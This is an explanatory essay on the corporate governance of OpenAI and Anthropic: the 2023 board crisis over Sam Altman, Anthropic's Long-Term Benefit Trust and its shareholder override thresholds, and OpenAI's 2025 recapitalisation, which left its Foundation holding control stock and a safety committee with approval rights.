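OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation without stock. Delaware allows such a corporation to have members who vote much as shareholders do, but OpenAI had no members. Its directors chose their own successors and could remove one another by majority vote, so no investor could buy control of the board or vote it out.

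Directors of a Delaware charity owe the same duties of care and loyalty as other directors, but they owe them to the charity and its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. OpenAI's founding document stated that its technology would benefit the public and that the corporation was not organised for anyone's private gain. Its directors could therefore openly give up money for the public's sake, which Henry Ford lost his case for doing.

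A charity has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, so the state attorney general enforces its directors' fiduciary duties on the public's behalf. For OpenAI that meant Delaware's attorney general, because it was incorporated there, and California's, because it operated and held its assets there. Fellow directors can usually sue too, but people who stand to benefit from a charity generally cannot. Attorneys general have small staffs to oversee many thousands of charities, and they mostly look for theft and self-dealing. They are unlikely to step in because a board weighed a technical risk badly.

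In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. According to TIME, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote most of it while he was OpenAI's vice president for research. The charter describes OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" as "to humanity", but no member of humanity could enforce that duty in court. In it, OpenAI also promises that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Two respondents to the 2023 survey suggested that every such company should have a clause like this.

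### Investors with a limit on their profits

Donations did not pay for the computing power that OpenAI needed. Its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, a limited partnership that the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a cap, which for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

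An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the charity. But the cap made no difference until an investor reached it. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $300 million still gained from every further rise in value, as an ordinary shareholder would.

Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies more freedom than ordinary corporations to reduce or remove fiduciary duties by agreement. OpenAI used this freedom in its agreement with investors, which put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In it, OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also announced that only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at any one time,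 and that directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing on its own cloud service. It was entitled to a large share of OpenAI's future profits but had no seat on the board.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman the president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever the chief scientist. The other three, who did not work for OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

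On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman. They told him on a video call at noon and then removed Brockman as chair. The board announced publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft reportedly learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

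On Saturday a senior executive, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with wrongdoing, safety, security or finance. Investors, who had a deal at stake, pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors meanwhile discussed a merger with Anthropic, but no merger followed.

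Talks to bring Altman back failed on Sunday. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who wanted Altman back. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November employees published a letter demanding that the whole board reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. The letter had about 500 signatures in the morning and more than 700 by night, out of a staff of about 770. Sutskever signed it and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

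Late on 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Nobody had the votes to remove the departing directors, who gave up their seats in a negotiated settlement. In return, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an independent investigation.

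### What each side said about the firing

Toner gave her fullest account on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures several times. After she co-wrote a paper that he thought criticised OpenAI, he tried to push her off the board, which she said he did by telling other directors things that were untrue. Two executives had separately complained to the board about him. Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

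Altman said he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection, though he had earlier apologised for mishandling his dispute with a former director. Taylor replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. The company said Altman had no financial interest in the startup fund.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, with access to more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for moving quickly, giving key stakeholders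 no warning and not hearing Altman's side.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale treated Toner's specific allegations. But the firm's finding about safety is compatible with her account. A board that objects to no particular release can still conclude that it cannot oversee safety, because it does not trust what the chief executive tells it. Shear, whom the directors had hired, also said that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The episode is therefore much better evidence of what happens when a nonprofit board dismisses a popular chief executive than of how such a board chooses between safety and revenue on a particular product.

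### Why a board with the legal power lost

No court or regulator reversed Altman's dismissal, and WilmerHale confirmed that the directors were entitled to make it. Some investors reportedly looked into suing, but they had signed an agreement that put the mission first. The legal structure worked as its designers intended, but the board still agreed to reinstate Altman within five days.

Most employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI paid them partly in units that rose in value with the company. A planned sale of these units valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the valuation earlier that year, and might not have gone ahead without Altman. Employees had other reasons, including loyalty to him and anger at a decision that nobody would explain, and some reportedly felt pressure from colleagues to sign. These motives can't be separated. But the profit cap, designed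 to keep financial interests from controlling the company, didn't reduce employees' financial incentive to bring him back, because it was far above what their units were worth.

Microsoft, an investor with no vote, could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and nearly everything they needed to continue their work. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft held a licence to its technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a charity whose subsidiary had lost most of its staff, while the same researchers built the same models at a company with an ordinary duty to its shareholders.

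The directors then weakened their position further by not explaining themselves. They had questioned Altman's honesty but gave no public examples by which people could judge the accusation. Toner later said that they had prepared in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. That reasonably explains their silence before the vote, but not in the days after it. Detailed charges might have exposed the executives who had complained, or invited a defamation suit. Even so, by Monday the employees were choosing between a leader they knew and four directors who had given one sentence of reasons, and one of the four had changed sides.

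Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had argued the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart, and so had to resign at once. She had replied that the mission came first, and had told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with it. She was right that a charity's directors need not keep a business alive for its investors' sake. But they also have to protect the charity's assets, and the nonprofit's main asset was its control of the company. Destroying the company would have served the mission only if the staff had not then moved to Microsoft. By that standard the settlement was defensible, because the nonprofit kept its legal control and the directors obtained an investigation.

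OpenAI's directors had no successor whom the staff would accept and no other supplier of computing power lined up. In 2025, by contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation's own chair took over Novo Nordisk's board.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-regulation would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments had to play an active part. On the weekend of the firing, according to TIME, Anthropic's customers and investors kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not.

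## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the listing, 2021 to mid-2026

Israel's answer was accurate because in November 2023 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body Anthropic had created to protect its mission, could elect only one of the company's five directors and had not yet chosen one. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they had kept a conventional board that answered to shareholders. But they planned for the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, to elect one director, then two, then a majority. The trustees' power rests on a type of trust that courts long refused to uphold.

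### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, one person hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for someone else, the beneficiary. If a grandmother leaves $100,000 in trust for her grandson and the trustee spends it on a car for himself, the grandson can sue. English judges decided early on that a trust needs someone who can sue to enforce it. In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman left money to a bishop for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he chose. The court held the trust invalid, partly because nobody could have sued to enforce it.

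Charitable trusts were the main exception, since the attorney general can enforce them for the public. Courts also tolerated a few small trusts for purposes such as feeding a pet or tending a grave, if the trustee was willing to carry them out.

Legislatures later solved the problem by letting the trust document name someone to enforce the trust. Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code allows noncharitable purpose trusts, which serve a stated aim and have no beneficiaries. The model trust law that many other states have copied limits most such trusts to 21 years. Delaware has no such limit, which suits a trust meant to outlast a company's founders.

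In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how they used this law to design the Trust while serving as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Five voting trustees make the decisions. A Delaware trust company also serves, with a few administrative powers, mainly to make sure that Delaware's courts and law apply. The trust agreement names two possible enforcers, Anthropic itself and any group of shareholders who have held enough of the company's stock for long enough.

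The lawyers do not explain why they did not make the Trust a charity. The most likely reason is that its purpose, like the company's, includes a fair balance with shareholders' profits, and a charity cannot exist partly to make investors money. The choice also avoided oversight by the attorneys general, who supervise charities but have no similar role in a private purpose trust.

### The 2023 design

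In 2021, Anthropic's first year, its investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Over the next two years, Anthropic had lawyers and scholars look for weaknesses in the plan, and the committee became the Trust.

Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument about harm to outsiders, much like the one in the earlier example of the $1.5 trillion company. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic also said that safety and revenue usually support each other, and that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It had extreme events in mind, such as pressure to launch a model before anyone had properly checked it for catastrophic risks.

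When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in May 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock has almost no economic value, like the charity's special share in the worked example. It lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors and entitles them to advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give them five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes.

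The Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. The charter set the last increase for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, and Anthropic raised the money years before the deadline. Anthropic said it increased the Trust's seats gradually because a young company works best with few people to consult, and because a slow start would leave time to fix mistakes. Shareholders elected the other directors, and the Series C and later investors had their own seat.

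Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, so the other trustees regularly review each of them. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time.

A separate agreement lets the trustees ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse requests that, for example, would expose customers' confidential information or cost far more than they were worth. The trustees have a clear right to information, but they still have to know what to ask for.

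### How shareholders could override the trustees

The designers included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority in 2023. The figures came out in 2024, when AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, got the charter from the State of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) quotes two alternative ways for shareholders to make such changes, both of which became harder in November 2025.

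| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All general votes together, not counting Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Or each of three groups separately: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| First-round (Series A) preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

Suppose the founders held 20% of the general votes. From November 2025, outside investors who wanted to get rid of the Trust would have at most 80%, too little for the first route. The second route needs three quarters of the founders' stock. The investors would therefore need the founders' support, and with it either route could succeed.

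The override thus protected the Trust best against investors acting alone. It gave much less protection if the founders and the investors both wanted to release a product that the trustees thought dangerous. That matters because OpenAI's chief executive and investors took the same side against its board in November 2023. The 20% is an assumption, however. AI Lab Watch tried to work out who held Anthropic's votes and concluded that there was not enough public information, partly because some investors' shares carried votes and others' did not.

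Changing these parts of the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three elected by the Trust. The trustees could also replace a director who seemed likely to vote to weaken the Trust, if they acted in time.

Shareholders may be able to get around the board by amending the trust agreement. According to Morley and colleagues, a supermajority of shareholders can amend that agreement as well as the charter. If the board has no say in such an amendment, shareholders could change the rules on who serves as a trustee without changing Class T's powers. Different people would then vote the stock that elects most of the directors.

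loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, reaches a related conclusion from a version of the charter that Anthropic adopted shortly before its listing. In that version, nobody can convert Class T into ordinary shares without the Trust's consent, and nothing else lets shareholders override it. The post infers that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch had also puzzled over a clause that seemed to prevent Anthropic from disempowering the Trust while Class T existed. The two readings cover different versions of the charter, so they do not prove that either author was wrong, but both make the trust agreement the document that matters most.

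### Who can take the trustees to court

The second limit is that Anthropic and certain shareholders have the right to enforce the trust. AI Lab Watch at first suspected a loophole that could let investors take control of the trustees. A commenter with some knowledge of trust law replied that someone has to be able to sue trustees who stray from their purpose, and that a trust without beneficiaries must name that person. AI Lab Watch later reported an independent opinion that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

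That reading seems right, but the clause protects shareholders' financial interests better than it protects safety. If the trustees filled the board with people who wanted to shut down a profitable and safe business, shareholders would have a strong reason to sue, and could point out that the trustees must ensure a balance that includes shareholders' financial interests. If the trustees instead kept re-electing directors who had ignored warnings about a dangerous model, shareholders might well be making money and so have little reason to complain. Anthropic could sue in its own name, but its board would normally make that decision, and the trustees would have elected most of the board.

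Members of the public can't enforce the trust, just as they can't enforce the company's public benefit purpose.

The trustees may owe a duty to the other shareholders too. The Trust has been entitled to fill a majority of the board's seats since November 2024, so it arguably fits Delaware's 2025 definition of a controlling shareholder. If it does, the law would bar the trustees from knowingly harming the other shareholders when they vote the Class T stock. No court has ruled on how that duty would fit with the trustees' duty to the Trust's purpose.

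### What Anthropic did not publish

Delaware gives out a company's charter on request, but the trust agreement is a private contract. It was still not public on 7 October 2026, according to loops. Outsiders therefore could not check:

- how much stock shareholders must hold, and for how long, before they can enforce the trust
- whether those shareholders could ask a court only to correct the trustees or also to dissolve the trust
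- whether amending the trust agreement needs the same majorities as amending the charter, and whether the board has a vote
- how many trustees must agree to elect or remove a director
- whether the trustees have any positive duty to see that the company makes a profit

The fourth item became more important as trustees left. For long periods the Trust had only three members. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could choose most of the directors of one of the world's most valuable private companies.

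### What the trustees could make happen

After OpenAI's crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the company's chief executive, president or any other employee, even after it had elected three of the five directors (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*).

The Trust itself cannot dismiss a chief executive, but the board can, and the Trust would have elected a majority of the directors. If the trustees came to believe that the chief executive was hiding test results, they could explain their concern to the three directors they had elected. If one of them disagreed, the trustees could replace that director, and the new majority could then vote to dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI adviser who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, was asked whether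 a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic. "Yes, I think we could," she said, though she thought Anthropic had made stability a priority.

The law makes this process slower and less certain than a direct order. The directors whom the Trust elects owe the same duties as the others, so they can't simply do what the trustees ask. A director who examined the test results and agreed with the trustees could vote to dismiss a chief executive, but would breach those duties by doing so only to please them.

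Outside a crisis, the trustees had weaker powers. They could advise the board and managers, ask for information and decline to re-elect a director. They could not delay a product themselves, but this does not show how much they influenced the safety policies the board adopted.

Delaware law generally lets shareholders act by written consent without a meeting, and the Trust is the only holder of its class. Unless the charter or the trust agreement set a slower process, the trustees could have filled their empty board seats in a day, so on paper the vacancies were a small handicap. But they would have needed willing candidates who already knew the company, and OpenAI's directors found it difficult to recruit people in the middle of a crisis.

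### The trustees

| Trustee | Best known as | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
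| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | 2026, after Cuéllar | |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees did not replace either until Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment. The Trust therefore had three of its five members for about 14 months, and both increases in its share of the board's seats happened during that time. It returned to three members in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar was joining and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms.

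Bernanke's arrival brought the Trust to four members. It did not return to full size until October 2026, nearly three years after Matheny left, when it added the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The Trust also lost technical expertise when Christiano left. He was the only founding trustee who had made a career of technical AI safety research. The next two trustees to join came from national security and law, although Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. Trustees can hire or consult technical experts, but in an emergency a large part of the Trust's job might be to judge whether a chief executive's assurances about a model are sound, and it had no specialist of its own.

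### The directors the Trust elected

Anthropic has announced that the Trust elected three directors, but the fourth has to be inferred. The table lists each appointment alongside the date when the Trust could first have filled a seat.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Seat available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and head of Confluent, a data company | May 2024 | Autumn 2023 |
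| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | July 2024 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and White House official | February 2026 | November 2024 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drugmaker Novartis | Between mid-February and 1 May 2026 | Unclear, on a larger board |

Anthropic said that the Trust had appointed Kreps, and announced at the same time that Luke Muehlhauser, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was leaving the board. Anthropic said the Trust had also appointed Hastings. *Investing.com* reported his appointment on 28 May 2025 in *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors* (2025).

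When Anthropic (2026) announced Liddell's appointment on 13 February 2026, it said only that shareholders and the Trust elect the board, not which of them had elected him. When the Trust made the next appointment, Narasimhan, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, and listed all seven members. The Trust must therefore have appointed at least four. Dario and Daniela Amodei are founders who hold seats elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital, holds the investors' seat. That leaves Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell, so the Trust must have elected Liddell too. loops also lists him among the Trust's directors.

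The Trust filled each of its seats late. It elected Kreps about eight months after the planned date, Hastings ten months after it gained a second seat and Liddell 15 months after it gained a third. Shareholders' directors therefore outnumbered the Trust's until February 2026, although the Trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024. Liddell's appointment gave each side three directors, and Narasimhan's gave the Trust its first majority, about a year and a half after it could have had one. Anthropic still met its original public promise of a Trust majority within four years, a year early.

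Neither Anthropic nor the Trust publicly explained the delays. The trustees may have been searching carefully, or may have been short of time with two colleagues missing. They may also have felt no urgency because they were satisfied with how the company was run. For most of this period, the Trust could have appointed a majority of the board but had not done so.

The delays could also have affected votes. By 7 October 2026 the Trust had lost its majority again. Loops's list no longer includes Kreps and shows Hastings, Liddell, Narasimhan and an empty seat on the Trust's side. Under the charter in force by then, the chief executive breaks ties, so if three directors elected by the Trust had wanted to hold back a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei would have decided.

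The four appointees are experienced executives, and Narasimhan has guided more than 35 new medicines through one of the strictest approval systems in any industry. None had worked mainly on AI safety. The Trust's formal purpose is to balance profit with the public interest, so the choices are defensible, but they make it harder to predict how the majority would vote if the two conflicted sharply.

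### Criticism and the designers' answer

In May 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch, 2024) made the most detailed criticism of the Trust, arguing that Anthropic had never shown that it could do anything the shareholders disliked. It added that investors might hold enough votes to abolish the Trust, and that this threat alone could keep the trustees quiet. Anthropic knew which details outsiders needed and had kept them private, so AI Lab Watch suspected that they were unflattering. The post asked Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement, or at least to let an independent auditor read it and report.

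Several readers thought "powerless" went too far. One pointed out that a simple majority of shareholders, the usual standard for control of a company, evidently could not overrule the Trust, and that legal and political limits on a power do not abolish it. Another replied that OpenAI's board had also had real legal powers and had still failed to make its decision last. A third suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the terms secret because they were strong and it did not want to alarm investors. The author doubted this, because Anthropic sometimes boasted of the Trust's independence.

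The charter answered part of the criticism. After reading it, the critic found no major problems and later came to think, tentatively, that the override thresholds were very reasonable. He was still concerned about the Trust's empty seats and the unpublished agreement.

The designers had defended the override in advance. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet offering it as an example for others to follow. Anthropic argued that such arrangements are rarely right at the first attempt, so the company needed a way to correct mistakes even if the trustees disagreed. Morley and colleagues also presented the override as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees' actions, and explained that the required majority rises as the technology becomes more powerful.

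This is a good argument for having an override, because without one a handful of people who choose their own successors and have no money at stake could control a company permanently, however badly they did it. But it doesn't justify keeping the agreement secret. Other companies can learn from the experiment only if they can see its terms, and investors and the public could have judged the safeguard better if they had been able to read the agreement. The lawyers also worked for Anthropic as advisers, so their account can't substitute for an independent reading.

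In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but concluded that it had not resolved the tension, because a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June and published its prospectus in October. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the prospectus let the Trust keep its majority of the board and gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters.

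## OpenAI's conversion and who can enforce its mission, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity, whereas Anthropic began as a company with shareholders and gave a trust some power over them. Once OpenAI's investors wanted ordinary shares, it had to decide how much of the charity's power to keep. After the November 2023 firing, the nonprofit still controlled the business, and its directors still owed their duties to its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

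### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's leaders had thought about changing the nonprofit's control of the company well before the board fired Altman. In February 2022 he shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control", according to evidence in Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. Investors added pressure in late 2024 by putting in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profits, as The Fletcher School explains.

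OpenAI announced its conversion plan on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own stock reportedly worth about $30 billion, but would have no more power than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California would also have lost most of their influence, because they supervise charities, not PBCs.

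Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when news of OpenAI's conversion plan first came out. She hired outside lawyers and the bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a campaign called Not For Private Gain, run by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups, published *An Open Letter* against the plan. *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, not to build AGI itself. It therefore treated control over how OpenAI develops AGI as part of the charity's purpose, which no amount of stock could make up for losing.

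OpenAI reversed course on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the two attorneys general with prompting the change. OpenAI may also have wanted protection from a takeover. In February the Financial Times had reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off an unsolicited bid from Elon Musk.

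In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out a gap in the revised plan. The existing for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission first, but directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would therefore choose directors with a weaker duty to the mission than before.

### Who owned what after 28 October 2025

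OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the percentages below and the value of the Foundation's stake. The other two values are calculated from those figures.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
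| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant.

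In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. An OpenAI witness put the original caps at "north of $250 billion" in total, and later investments raised them. Microsoft's first $13 billion entitled it to as much as $92 billion, part of which was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the caps had stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit would have done better under the old terms once the company had paid out more than about $338 billion over its lifetime. At that point, its new 26% stake and its old right to profits above the caps would each have brought it about $88 billion. If the caps had reached $1 trillion, the break-even point would be about $1.35 trillion. These figures leave out the warrant and the stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before. OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was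 fair.

### The Foundation's Class N stock

The Foundation controls OpenAI through Class N stock, a separate class that only the Foundation holds. This control does not come from its 26% stake, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of its control. The stock's main terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, and in the statement of no objection that Jennings issued the next day. The two documents contain 20 commitments in total.

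Class N gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The memorandum also gives it the power to remove them, but doesn't describe that power as "sole" because OpenAI Group's charter lets shareholders remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can do so by a two-thirds vote, but can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

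The other shareholders would find it hard to use the shared right to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carried one vote, they held 74% of the votes at closing and needed about 67%, so about nine tenths of their votes would have had to favor removal. Microsoft could have blocked the attempt by itself. Even if they succeeded, they could remove only two directors a year from a board of seven, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal still matters to a director who expects to annoy investors, and it will grow if new share sales shrink the Foundation's stake.

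The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create other stock that votes on directors (with an exception for shares that it issues in acquisitions)
- amend its charter or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that harms Class N "disproportionately and adversely"

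The charity in the earlier worked example could lose its special share through a merger. OpenAI's terms prevent that, but they still allow an amendment that harms every class of stock equally.

These rights last only while the Foundation holds the stock, and its board can decide to give the stock up. The attorneys general get at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or an amendment that materially reduces the rights of Class N. California's attorney general must also be notified before either headquarters leaves the state. The memorandum does not list a simple surrender of the stock among the events that require notice, though an attorney general would presumably call that a change of control. Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until it has all the material facts. An attorney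 general who objected could not veto the decision, and would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court.

### The rule that only the mission counts

The most unusual term is in OpenAI Group's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The legal basis for the clause is section 141(a) of the Delaware Code.

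| | Ordinary Delaware PBC | OpenAI Group, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must consider | Shareholders' finances, the people affected and the stated benefit | The mission alone |
| May they release a risky model because it would earn shareholders $3 billion? | Yes, if they have informed themselves and weighed the risk | No |
| May they hold it back at shareholders' permanent expense? | Yes | Yes, and they must if the mission requires it |

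On everything else, including prices, salaries and acquisitions, OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary balancing duty.

The rule is stronger than the balancing duty on paper. It also removes some of the directors' protection. Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the MPower case under a safe harbour for balancing decisions, but a director who must consider only one interest has nothing to balance. A court might therefore apply the business judgment rule instead, and might find that a director who knowingly took shareholders' profits into account acted in bad faith. No court has considered either point.

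Directors can still consider money under the mission. A director could sincerely argue that revenue from a new model will pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead. The rule allows both arguments because they concern humanity's benefit, and both usually favour the release. The rule forbids approving the release to make shareholders richer. A plaintiff would have to show which of these reasons actually motivated the board.

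The mission's wording makes this easier for directors, because it mentions benefit to humanity but not safety. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. The memorandum does require OpenAI Group to publish the OpenAI Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles and promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI. Not For Private Gain welcomed this requirement but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

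#### What counts as a safety issue

The memorandum applies the rule to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" but does not define them. It does include among them every decision that members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee make in that role, and the committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. The answers below follow from that wording, but a court could disagree.

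| Decision | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon | Yes |
| Letting AI agents reach the internet during training | Almost certainly, since this is part of development |
| Cutting the safety team to pay for more computing | Arguable: a budget decision with consequences for safety |
| Lobbying against an AI safety law | Probably not |
| Raising the price of ChatGPT | No |

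Not For Private Gain faulted the rule for not expressly covering lobbying. Nearly a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security". The board initially classifies each decision, and that classification determines which duty applies.

### The safety committee and the two boards

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The memorandum calls for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Neither this contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before making any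 material change to that authority.

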